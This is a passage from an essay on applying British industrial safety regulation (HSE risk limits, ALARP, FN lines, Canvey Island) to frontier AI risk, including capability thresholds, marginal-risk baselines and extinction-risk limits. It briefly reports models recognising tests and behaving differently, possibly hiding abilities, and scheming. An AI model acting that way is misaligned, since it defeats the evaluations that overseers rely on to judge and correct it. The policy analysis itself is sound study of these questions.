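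Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. A steel pressure vessel responds the same way to a given pressure whether or not an inspector is present. If a model behaves differently under test, its results may be poor evidence of how it will behave in use.

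*CENTRY* (2026) explains that AI risk depends on more than the model itself and can change with the data, the computing power or the conditions of use. A model's parameters do not wear out as a reactor's parts do, but a developer could still need to reassess an unchanged model.

### Capability thresholds

AI companies partly avoid the problem of measuring a changing risk by watching for particular abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical".

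On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on recent tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to concerns about Astra, a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and rapid progress in OpenAI's research. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

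With a capability threshold, OpenAI did not have to estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyber-attack, or wait for one to happen, before taking precautions. It could act while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. A company can also apply the same definition to its next model, even if that model works differently.

The company's threshold is then no longer directly tied to risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises developers for not specifying whether a threshold concerns a model's ability alone or what a particular kind of person could do with it. A model may greatly help an expert break into a well-protected network but be unable to help a beginner do so.

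Even a precise threshold does not represent a fixed level of risk. Suppose a model can find a certain kind of software flaw. That ability becomes less dangerous if defenders use it to repair most of those flaws and more dangerous if criminals build tools around it, but the model stays on the same side of the threshold in both cases.

Thresholds also cover only the abilities that somebody thought to include. Stelling and colleagues found that companies concentrate on familiar categories such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons instead of establishing ways to find risks outside them. A model that recognises tests may also hide an ability that the thresholds do cover.

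The thresholds and the tests for them may also need to change. Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. Such revisions may be sensible, but they make it harder to hold a company to its original promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone.

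### Marginal risk

Developers also judge a model by its marginal risk compared with a chosen baseline. This is often reasonable. If anyone can find instructions for a crime with a web search, a chatbot that repeats them may add little danger. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, add that people can usefully compare models even when they are unsure of the absolute probabilities, which avoids some of the difficulty of estimating likelihoods without frequency data.

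*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using marginal risk mainly for dangers that already exist, such as cyber-attacks, and not for new ones, such as an AI system that escapes human control. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers don't consistently say which they use. With a post-AI baseline, each new model can look only slightly more dangerous than those already available, while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

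Suppose a certain kind of disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. A rule allows any new model that raises this chance by no more than 10% compared with the models already available. If 24 successive models each raise it by the full 10%, the chance grows almost tenfold, to nearly 1 in 10,000 a year, even though every developer has obeyed the rule. A developer whose model would raise the risk by 21% could also comply by splitting the increase across two releases that each raise it by 10%.

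A fixed baseline would prevent this. If the rule compared every model with the original 1 in 100,000 and allowed the risk to at most double, it would stop the eighth release. Anthropic uses a similar baseline for one of its thresholds on chemical and biological weapons. The threshold depends on whether a model could replace experts whom a team would otherwise need. Anthropic gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of the baseline.

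The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers company safety frameworks especially valuable for models that create heightened marginal risk. But Williams and colleagues report that it has also warned about "risk creep". Raman and colleagues call it a "slippery slope" to make open-weight releases depend on comparisons with a company's previous releases.

#### Using competitors as the baseline

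Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI, for instance, said it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It would do this only if the overall risk did not meaningfully increase, and it would announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

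OpenAI would struggle to know whether these conditions held, because it would need to judge how capable its rival's model is and how strong that model's safeguards are, some of which the rival may keep secret. Relaxing its own safeguards would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals already knew about the other model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. Accidents, such as harmful medical advice, would probably increase as more people used poorly protected models.

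The deeper objection is that other people's recklessness does not normally make it acceptable to endanger the public. An airline could not persuade a regulator to relax its maintenance rules by pointing out that a rival's aircraft crashed more often. Williams and colleagues also imagine a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner could argue that taking precautions would have made no difference, because exposure at the other four would still have caused the cancer. Courts in some jurisdictions would nevertheless hold all five owners liable.

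Anthropic offers the best defence of marginal reasoning. If a careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The world might then be more dangerous than if the careful developer had continued. A company that cannot influence its rivals has to consider this. But if every company reasons this way, none stops, even if all would prefer a general pause. The argument also does not establish how much total risk is too much.

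Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies going ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. When this argument is a major part of the justification, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. These rules make the reasoning easier to challenge, but they do not limit the industry's total risk.

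ALARP also involves marginal reasoning, since a company weighs the cost of each precaution against the risk it would remove. But in the British framework, the company does this only after meeting an upper limit on the risk from its plant, and a dangerous factory next door does not raise that limit. A regulator could set a similar limit for AI because, unlike a single developer, it can apply the same rule to every company in its jurisdiction.

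### How British regulators handle change

The British system already allows for more change than the stability objection implies. According to HSE's 1992 account, a nuclear operator needed consent for important steps in building, commissioning and running a station. It had to shut down each reactor periodically for inspection and needed permission to restart it. One inspector was usually responsible for each major site and aimed to spend at least a quarter of their time there.

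A licence condition also requires operators to review their safety cases. ONR's *LC 15*, a December 2025 guide to the condition, suggests reviews annually or during a shutdown, in full about every ten years, and after an incident. The operator compares its plant with current standards for new plants, and must fix each shortfall or explain why a fix is not reasonably practicable. HSE noted that standards rise partly because people come to expect more, so an operator may eventually close an old station instead of paying to improve it.

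#### Consents and inspectors

Staged consents are probably the easiest of these measures to transfer. OpenAI's response to Astra shows that a developer can stop work within days when a test gives a worrying result. A regulator could require developers to get its consent before a large training run, internal use of the model, and release.

The main difference is that OpenAI itself chose when to pause and when its safeguards were good enough to resume, whereas a nuclear operator needs the regulator's permission. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, assess its models and safeguards on site. Their work resembles a nuclear inspector's, but a voluntary pilot does not give them a regulator's legal powers.

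New abilities could still appear between consents, so the developer would also have to monitor the model continuously. This is expensive but clearly possible: OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. For an open-weight model, consent to release has to be the final one, because nobody can recall the copies.

#### Reviews without settled standards

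A review every ten years would be far too slow for AI, but periodic reviews can be more frequent. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis whenever it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. Finding a standard for reviewers to apply is harder. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI to the speed of technological change. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, although the version numbers suggest that only the first was a major rewrite. It also describes outside review of its reports as an experiment, because there are no established organisations or procedures for such review.

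HSE's stricter benchmark for new nuclear stations may be harder to copy for AI. HSE could demand more of new reactors because engineering had improved. Newer AI models may have better safeguards, but they also have more dangerous abilities. If regulators based the benchmark on the level of safety the latest models could achieve, it could become weaker over time.

Without settled good practice, AI developers would have to justify their precautions from first principles, as ONR expects for any new hazard. A regulator would need enough expertise to challenge each argument, and could not simply treat the industry's habits as good practice. If it did, the legal standard could fall when all the leading companies relaxed their safeguards together, which would bring back the problem of a moving baseline.

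The speed of AI development also depends partly on the rules. Nuclear inspectors can keep up because an operator cannot start a reactor until they approve it. An AI regulator with the same power could delay a model until it finished its review, though developers in other countries might continue. Without that power, even a regulator that worked very fast might review a model that its developer had already replaced.

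## What does a limit written for one person say about a risk to everyone?

Even if a regulator could estimate the yearly chance that an AI system kills everyone, and could review each new model in time, it would still need a limit to compare the estimate with. HSE's limit for the public, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, applies to the most exposed person near a single plant. The objection is that this limit is far too lax for a catastrophe that kills everyone at once.

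### From the nearest neighbour to the whole world

A limit for the most exposed person works well near a factory because the danger falls with distance. If the nearest neighbour's risk is tolerable, people further away face a smaller one. HSE estimated in 1992 that most people living near a modern nuclear station would have a risk of about 1 in a million a year, and that the average person elsewhere in Britain would have a much lower one. Protecting the nearest neighbour therefore keeps the total number of deaths small. At the chlorine plant in the earlier example, only 320 people shared the risk, and the expected total was 0.004 deaths a year.

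In a global catastrophe nobody lives outside the affected area, so everyone is as exposed as the nearest neighbour. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing all 8.2 billion people. Each person's individual risk is 1 in 10,000, which is just tolerable under the public limit. The expected number of deaths is:

8.2 billion × 1/10,000 = 820,000 a year.

The expected number of deaths a year is an average over many possible years. In almost all of them nobody would die, but there would be about a 1% chance of everyone dying within a century. Even at HSE's "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million a year, the expected number would be 8,200 deaths a year.

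The same problem affects the earlier calculation that turned a 5% survey answer into 1 in 10,000 per developer per year, because that figure met only the limit for one person.

In 1992 HSE called individual risk "not an adequate measure of the total risks", because the number of people in danger also matters. One of its examples is a supermarket near a hazardous site. Each customer is there too briefly to run much risk, but an accident while the shop is full would be a disaster. HSE therefore treated a shop holding 100 people at its busiest as equivalent to ten houses when it advised planning authorities.

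### Extending the limit on multiple deaths

HSE also has a criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. In its 2001 guidance, HSE regards the risk from a single major industrial activity as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

To judge accidents of other sizes, analysts draw an FN line, a limit on a graph that plots how often events killing N or more people may happen against N. Both scales go up in powers of ten. If the line has a slope of −1, an accident that is ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. Starting from HSE's figure and continuing to the whole world population gives:

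1/5,000 × 50/8.2 billion = 1.2 in a trillion a year, approximately.

This is about 82 million times stricter than 1 in 10,000. At every point on the line, the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths is 0.01 expected deaths a year, or one per century. The AI system in the example would cause 820,000 expected deaths a year, which is 82 million times as many.

The two limits agree when an accident would kill exactly 100 people and nobody else is at risk. The individual limit is stricter for fewer people, and the FN line is stricter for more. In a village of 300, the FN line is only three times stricter, so it makes little difference which limit the regulator uses.

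The result depends on the line's starting point and slope. In 1992 HSE described an earlier line that a government advisory committee had drawn through 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. Some analysts prefer a steeper slope, because people may fear one large disaster more than many small accidents that kill as many people in total.

| Starting point | Slope | Highest tolerable yearly chance of killing everyone | Times stricter than 1 in 10,000 |
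|---|---|---|---|
| 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 | −1 | 12 in a trillion | 8.2 million |
| 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 | −1 | 1.2 in a trillion | 82 million |
| 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 | −2 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 130 trillion |
| 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 | −2 | 7.4 × 10⁻²¹ | 13 quadrillion |

Changing the slope from −1 to −2 changes the answer by a factor of at least 16 million, far more than the factor of 10 or 100 that comes from changing the starting point.

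### What happened at Canvey Island

Both starting points come from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where industrial installations endangered nearby residents. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, HSE's investigation began with a proposal to withdraw planning permission for another refinery, and the first report appeared in 1978. The companies then made safety improvements. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

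The criterion therefore has a democratic origin, which is unusual for a number of this kind. But ministers were deciding about a single existing site, not trying to set a general rule. HSE has also described the Canvey risk inconsistently. In the main text of its 1992 document, HSE put the chance of an accident causing more than 1,500 casualties at 1 in 5,000 a year, but in an appendix it gave the same frequency for 500 deaths. By 2001 the figure was 50 deaths, and HSE did not explain the change where it introduced the new figure.

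HSE warned in 2001 that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. If it may not be valid for those accidents, applying it to human extinction is much more doubtful. That would also mean extending it from 50 deaths to 8.2 billion, which is 164 million times as many.

HSE did extend the line in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, which was for inspectors of sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The guidance assumed a slope of −1 and noted that Britain had adopted no other criterion for societal risk. It also said that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. Companies were to take cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and perhaps make larger improvements when they replaced old plant. In practice, the limit on multiple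 deaths had less force than the limit for one person, even for the kind of site that HSE designed it for.

### Objections to FN lines

Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that FN lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

The unreasonable conclusions arise because whether a system counts as tolerable depends only on the point where its curve does worst against the line. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* illustrates this with a line equivalent to HSE's. A system with one kind of accident, exactly on the line, causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. A system with accidents of many sizes, whose curve touches the line all the way along, causes 0.075. Both systems are "just tolerable", even though the second causes 7.5 times as many expected deaths.

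Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example of the inconsistency. Suppose the limit for accidents killing N or more people is 1/N a year. One system kills 10 people once every 10 years, and another kills 100 people once every 100 years. Each is exactly at its limit. If a regulator assesses them together and doubles the allowance, the combined system should also be exactly at its limit. But accidents killing 10 or more happen 0.11 times a year, against an allowance of 0.2, and accidents killing 100 or more happen 0.01 times a year, against 0.02. The combined system appears to use only 55% of its allowance, although neither system has changed.

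Evans and Verlander would replace the lines with a rule of minimising expected harm. HSE took a similar approach in guidance it has since withdrawn, preferring expected deaths as a measure because recent research had questioned giving extra mathematical weight to large accidents.

This criticism is sound, but it does little to support applying the individual limit to extinction. A regulator could discard the FN line and cap expected deaths at 0.01 a year. The maximum allowed annual probability of an event that kills everyone would again be 1.2 in a trillion. Extending the line to the whole world population would increase the 7.5-fold discrepancy in Høj's example to about 23-fold, but that is still small compared with 82 million.

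The criticism is stronger for steeper slopes. Høj calculated that, if preventing one death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of −2 treats an accident that kills 1,000 people as if it caused almost 7 trillion francs of harm beyond the deaths themselves. With a slope of −3, the extra harm is about 7,000 trillion francs, at least 70 times the annual output of the world economy. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents explicitly instead of leaving them implicit in a slope. For extinction, those consequences would include the loss of future generations, whose value is a separate dispute.

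### How safe should a particle collider be?

The debate over the safety of the Brookhaven particle collider led to another attempt to set a limit on the risk of destroying humanity. Two groups of physicists had used the survival of the Moon and the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate how large the risk could be. One group put it below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life and called this bound "safe and stringent".

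Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bound by the world population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious bound allowed 60,000. Kent thought no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. If society is at least as averse to one huge disaster as to the same expected number of separate deaths, a risk as high as the bound would also be unacceptable. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world population.

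The panel leader's reaction is understandable, because the figure was an upper bound and the true risk may have been zero. Kent accepted this and did not dispute the separate theoretical arguments that the collider was safe. He questioned whether the bound alone was reassuring enough. Physicists could also appeal to well-tested theory, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory that rules out a catastrophe.

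Kent based an acceptable bound on British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted the yearly chance of certain serious accidents kept below 1 in a million, and Kent assumed that such an accident would typically kill about five people. Allowing the same expected number of deaths from a catastrophe that would kill all 6 billion people gives a limit of about 1 in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) a year. Kent suggested 10⁻²² if future lives count as well.

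Kent's limit is about 1,200 times stricter than the extended Canvey line, mainly because the waste policy was stricter to begin with. But the policy protected the members of the most exposed group, which could range from a few people to a few hundred. If Kent had assumed 300 deaths instead of five, the limit would have been 60 times looser. Kent's calculation therefore extends a limit designed for a small group in much the same way as the calculations above.

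#### Comparing with natural risks

Some people involved in collider policy discussed a more permissive standard, the "asteroid test". Kent reports an estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Humanity might survive such an impact, so the risk of extinction from asteroids is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. An experiment passes the test if its own risk is below about 1 in a billion.

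Kent was not persuaded. Everyone alive today will probably die within 120 years, but a company that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out how many die anyway. People may also be able to avoid the asteroid risk by learning to deflect asteroids.

HSE's own reasoning about background risk would lead to a stricter test. Its broadly acceptable level is one ten-thousandth of the background risk of death, and the same fraction of the asteroid risk is between 0.1 and 1 in a trillion. This is close to the extended Canvey line, but probably by coincidence.

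The most permissive limit is Arthur Compton's 3 in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere, which would mean about 25,000 expected deaths at today's population. Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, where the number came from. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", so it is a weak precedent for a limit on AI.

### Limits in other fields

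*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online collection of safety standards, shows how strict engineers are when far fewer lives are at stake. The American bridge standard sets a target failure probability of about 1 in 4,300 over a typical 75-year service life. National targets for large radioactive releases from nuclear reactors range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million a year.

Standards also tend to become stricter as the consequences grow. Under the American building standard, the target for sudden, widespread structural failure is 1 in 200,000 a year for a storage shed and 1 in 10 million for a hospital. American rules for space launches limit the risk to the most endangered member of the public to 1 in a million per launch, and separately limit the expected number of casualties among the whole public to 0.0001. A launch that could kill all 8.2 billion people would meet the second limit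 only if the chance of that was below about 1.2 in 100 trillion.

According to the collection, many people are too comfortable with probabilities of extinction far above the limits set for risks to individual lives. The comparison supports that general point, but it cannot provide a numerical limit for extinction risk, because the standards measure risk in different ways, such as per launch, per year or over the lifetime of a bridge, and some cover failures that may kill nobody.

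The collection also opposes "regulation asking for fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". Any limit near 1 in a trillion creates a serious danger of such regulation. By the earlier formula, demonstrating a risk of 1.2 in a trillion from experience would take about 2.5 trillion accident-free system-years. A theoretical argument would not be much better, because the chance that it contains a mistake would far exceed the limit.

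### Several developers and successive models

HSE's public limit applies to each plant separately, which is reasonable because few people live next to ten dangerous plants. But everyone is exposed to the risk of global catastrophe from every AI developer. If ten developers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of killing everyone, each person's total risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year. This equals HSE's limit for workers and is ten times its limit for the public.

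The total risk can grow as developers release more models. Suppose each of the ten developers releases two models a year, and every model stays in use with its own 1 in 10,000 yearly risk. After five years there would be 100 models, and the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 100 a year. Retiring old models would reduce this total, but developers can't retire open-weight models that others have already downloaded. The total leaves out any dangers that arise only when several models interact.

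HSE faced a similar problem with nuclear power. In 1992 it explained that any reactor in a programme could cause a major accident, so the risk that matters is the risk from "the whole family of plants". For that reason, its 1988 document had suggested a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of modern reactors. If 20 reactors shared that limit equally, each could have a risk of only 1 in 200,000 a year.

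HSE gave up the programme-wide limit in 1992. It wrote that there was clearly some maximum number of tolerable reactors, but that specifying it from risk estimates alone was "difficult or impossible". Nobody knew how risky future designs would be, and competing companies would propose new stations one at a time. HSE therefore applied a limit to each plant and left the total to a broad judgment that considered the benefits of nuclear power.

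Both of HSE's reasons apply to AI, where future models are even harder to predict and many companies compete. But HSE oversaw about 35 reactors, and no company could add another without a licence. A limit on each AI model would control total risk much less effectively unless a regulator could also restrict the number of models.

A regulator would also have to decide what counts as one activity. HSE's definition of a "single major industrial activity" includes everything one company controls at one location, or a whole pipeline or railway line that carries dangerous goods. For AI, one activity could mean a model, a company or the entire industry. If each model had its own risk allowance, a developer could increase its total by releasing more models.

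Scaling the allowance to the size of the industry would cause a similar problem. The committee that drew the 500-death line also calculated the risk per tonne of dangerous substances handled at Canvey and multiplied it by the tonnage handled in all of Britain. It used the result to decide which risks deserved closer study, but HSE reports that the committee could not decide whether this level, or any other, was intolerable for the nation. The AI equivalent would allow a greater chance of extinction as companies built more models.

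Evans and Verlander's consistency test also assumes that the risk allowed for two systems together should be the sum of the risks allowed for each. That makes sense for two chemical plants in different towns, but not for two developers who endanger the same people. For extinction, a regulator would need to set one total and divide it among the developers. On the extended Canvey line, ten developers would each be allowed a risk of about 0.12 in a trillion a year.

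No national regulator could control all of the risk. HSE noted in 1992 that an accident at some French reactors could in principle affect southern England, but it could not include those reactors in its calculation. For AI, most of the risk to people in any one country may come from developers elsewhere.

### Does the societal criterion answer the objection?

Defenders of the British framework can reply that HSE would never judge a global catastrophe by the individual limit alone. Under the 2001 guidance, regulators must consider both individual risk and societal concerns, and the total risk across a population may be unacceptable even when each person's average risk is low. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* says that judgments about gross disproportion under the ALARP duty should also reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

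This reply is correct. The figure of 820,000 expected deaths comes from using the wrong limit, so it does not show that the framework would approve of the risk. But anyone who wants to regulate AI this way must then rely on the least developed part of the framework, a single figure from one industrial site. HSE did not intend that figure for other kinds of hazard and did not enforce it as a standalone limit.

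The uncertainty about the right societal limit may matter less than it seems, because almost all expert estimates of the risk are above all of these limits. The loosest, the asteroid test, differs from the strictest line in the table by a factor of more than 100 billion, but it is 100,000 times stricter than HSE's limit for an individual member of the public. Expert estimates fall on both sides of that individual limit. Outliers aside, the lowest estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament work out at roughly 1 in 80 million a year, which is about 13 times too high to pass the asteroid test and 10,000 times above the extended Canvey line.

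These forecasts are crude, but a strict societal limit would make the earlier problem of proof worse. It would rule out any system that could plausibly cause extinction, so it would not help a regulator tell a careful developer from a reckless one. Anyone who wants to allow such systems under the British framework would have to argue openly for a much looser limit than the one ministers accepted at Canvey Island.

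## Can costs be weighed against an irreversible loss of everyone?

A developer that met an agreed limit on the chance of a global catastrophe would still have to make the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), by comparing the cost of each further precaution with the harm it would prevent. Critics object that this comparison doesn't work when the harm is the death of everyone. Depending on the assumptions, it would require almost any sacrifice, require nothing, or have no answer.

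### The ALARP calculation for extinction

Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance that an AI system kills everyone by 1 in 100,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, it would prevent:

8.2 billion × 1/100,000 = 82,000 expected deaths a year.

At £2 million per death, the rounded official value in the railway example, the benefit is £164 billion a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to adopt the precaution unless it cost more than £1.64 trillion a year, over half of Britain's annual output.

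At these prices, almost no effective precaution is grossly disproportionate, even closing down. Suppose closing down would cost a developer £50 billion a year. At £2 million each, the deaths of 8.2 billion people come to £16.4 quadrillion, or £164 quadrillion after multiplying by 10. The developer would therefore have to close down if its yearly risk of killing everyone exceeded about 1 in 3.3 million.

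This result is less absurd than it looks. A risk of 1 in 3.3 million means 2,500 expected deaths a year, more than die on Britain's roads, and it is not obvious that a £50 billion business should be free to impose it. The calculation also doesn't justify every precaution. The developer could refuse one that cost £10 billion a year and cut the risk by 1 in 10 billion, because it would prevent 0.82 expected deaths, worth about £16 million after weighting.

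The opposite objection is that a low enough guess at the risk removes the duty to take precautions. The table shows a precaution that cuts the risk by a tenth, under four estimates of that risk.

| Yearly chance of killing everyone | Where the estimate comes from | Expected deaths prevented a year | Most the developer must spend a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 trillion | A developer's invented guess | 0.00008 | £1,640 |
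| 1 in 80 million | Lowest forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, outliers aside | 10 | £205 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | HSE's limit for one member of the public | 82,000 | £1.64 trillion |
| 1 in 170 | Highest forecasts in the tournament, outliers aside | 4.8 million | £96 trillion |

The last figure is roughly what the whole world produces in a year. With estimates this far apart, a developer cannot use the calculation to decide how much to spend. But even on the lowest forecasts in the tournament, the developer would have to spend £205 million a year on this one precaution. To escape the duty, the developer would have to be far more confident than those forecasters that the catastrophe won't happen, and *Edwards* puts the burden of proof on the developer. The complaint is therefore a good reason not to let developers choose the probability themselves.

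### Infinite severity

Some people doubt that extinction has any finite cost. Feakins and colleagues reasoned that its severity would appear to be infinite, so any precaution that reduces its probability at all has infinite benefit. The arithmetic then can't be used to tell good precautions from bad ones. They cite a technique from OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. If each case of scheming led to extinction, this would be an enormous improvement, yet 10% of infinity and 1% of infinity are both infinite. The technique's benefit would be the difference between them, which is undefined.

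If losing everyone counts as an infinite loss, then closing the laboratory and keeping it open both have an infinite expected loss, because a world without advanced AI could still lose everyone to an engineered virus or an asteroid.

The gross disproportion test does not provide the way out that Feakins and colleagues hoped for. If a precaution's benefit is infinite, no finite cost can be grossly disproportionate to it, so the developer never reaches the point at which it may stop adding precautions. ALARP makes infinite severity harder to handle than an ordinary cost-benefit test does, or at best no easier.

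The person responsible could still judge, without numbers, that a further improvement was too slight to be worth making. Inspectors normally apply ALARP this way, and it may be sensible. But this approach sidesteps the difficulty by treating the loss as finite. And although it permits the developer to proceed, it doesn't settle whether anyone should tolerate the remaining chance of extinction.

Governments have another way to handle losses they cannot price. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public projects, explains that the peace maintained by defence is hard to value in money. Officials therefore usually compare defence proposals by how cheaply each achieves a given aim. A regulator could rank AI precautions in the same way. If two measures each cost £1 billion, and one cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 while the other cuts it by 1 in a million,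 the first is better whatever monetary value the regulator puts on avoiding extinction.

Ranking does not show when to stop, but British climate policy offers a model for deciding that. Parliament set a legally binding target for greenhouse gas emissions, and officials work out the value of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide from the cost of meeting the target, without first having to price the climate damage. An equivalent for AI would start with a political decision on the highest tolerable chance of extinction. Officials would then work out the value of each precaution from the cost of meeting that limit.

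### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Infinite values can also arise without anyone declaring a loss infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), in a result he called the dismal theorem.

Economists usually assume that an extra pound matters more to people the poorer they are. In one common version, each halving of a society's consumption makes an extra pound four times as valuable. If each further halving is half as likely as the one before, each step adds twice as much to the expected value of a future pound as the previous step (4 × 1/2 = 2), and the total grows without limit. If each further halving is instead ten times less likely, each step adds only 0.4 times as much as the previous one, and the total is finite.

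Weitzman argued that the first pattern is realistic when people must infer the range of possible outcomes from limited data. They cannot rule out a much wider range than the data suggest, so the probability of outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme (a "fat tail"). Society should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. To get a usable answer, Weitzman had to limit how bad the worst outcome could be, using a number similar to the value of preventing a fatality but for civilisation. The answer depended heavily on that number, and nobody knows what it should be.

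William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra pound rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would pay any sum to remove even the smallest chance of having nothing, which they don't do. In Nordhaus's own model, disaster required extreme assumptions about warming and its damage, and governments that failed to respond as the evidence grew.

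His point about behaviour applies equally to AI, because people do accept small chances of death in return for money, and the official value of preventing a fatality depends on their doing so. His point about governments responding applies less well, because warming takes decades, whereas an AI system that escaped human control might leave no time to change policy. For AI, Weitzman's theorem is better as a warning about how much a calculation depends on its worst cases than as proof that society should pay without limit.

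### What the official value leaves out

HSE explained in 2001 that its value of £1 million per death prevented meant that an average person would pay about £10 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. At £2 million, each person would pay £20, which comes to £164 billion for 8.2 billion people. The precaution in the example gives each person the kind of small reduction in risk that the official value describes. The common objection that values from small risks cannot apply to the loss of everyone is therefore too hasty.

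The objection becomes correct for large reductions in risk. If a precaution cut the chance of extinction by 50 percentage points, the same rate would require £1 million from every person on Earth, which few could pay. The UK government also warns that the official value is not the value of a life and is not intended for emergencies or rescues.

Another weakness is that the figure comes from British surveys. Average income worldwide is roughly a quarter of the British average, and poorer people can pay less for safety. If the value fell in proportion, the benefit would drop from £164 billion to about £41 billion. Treasury appraisals also usually count only effects on the UK. Among the UK's 70 million people, the precaution would prevent 700 expected deaths a year, worth £1.4 billion, or £14 billion with a factor of 10. A government could reasonably start with its own citizens when spending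 their taxes, but it is harder to defend a company that ignores most of the people it endangers.

The official value also mostly reflects what people would pay for their own safety. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) reports research, commissioned by HSE, on whether the value should be higher for deaths that people especially dread. In one study, 78 people chose between small increases in two risks, first without knowing the causes of death and then with that knowledge. They clearly dreaded murder, drowning, train accidents and fires in public places. But these risks were already low, which offset the dread, and the researchers recommended using the same value as for road deaths, then £1.38 million.

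A second study asked people to choose as citizens between programmes that would prevent 10, 15, 25 or 50 deaths. They gave priority to victims under 40, to those who were not to blame, and to those who would suffer for years before dying. Michael Spackman, who reviewed the wider literature for the same project, suggested that the scale of an accident may matter more to people thinking as citizens than to people thinking about their own safety.

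These findings give little guidance on extinction, because the largest loss in the citizens' choices was 50 deaths. They do suggest that valuing extinction by what people would pay for their own safety would understate the loss, because people asked that question have no reason to include the survival of their country, its culture or children not yet born, all of which would be lost together. Spackman concluded that cost-benefit analysis can never capture every important consideration, though he found nothing in the literature that reduced its role in decisions about public safety.

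### What irreversibility adds

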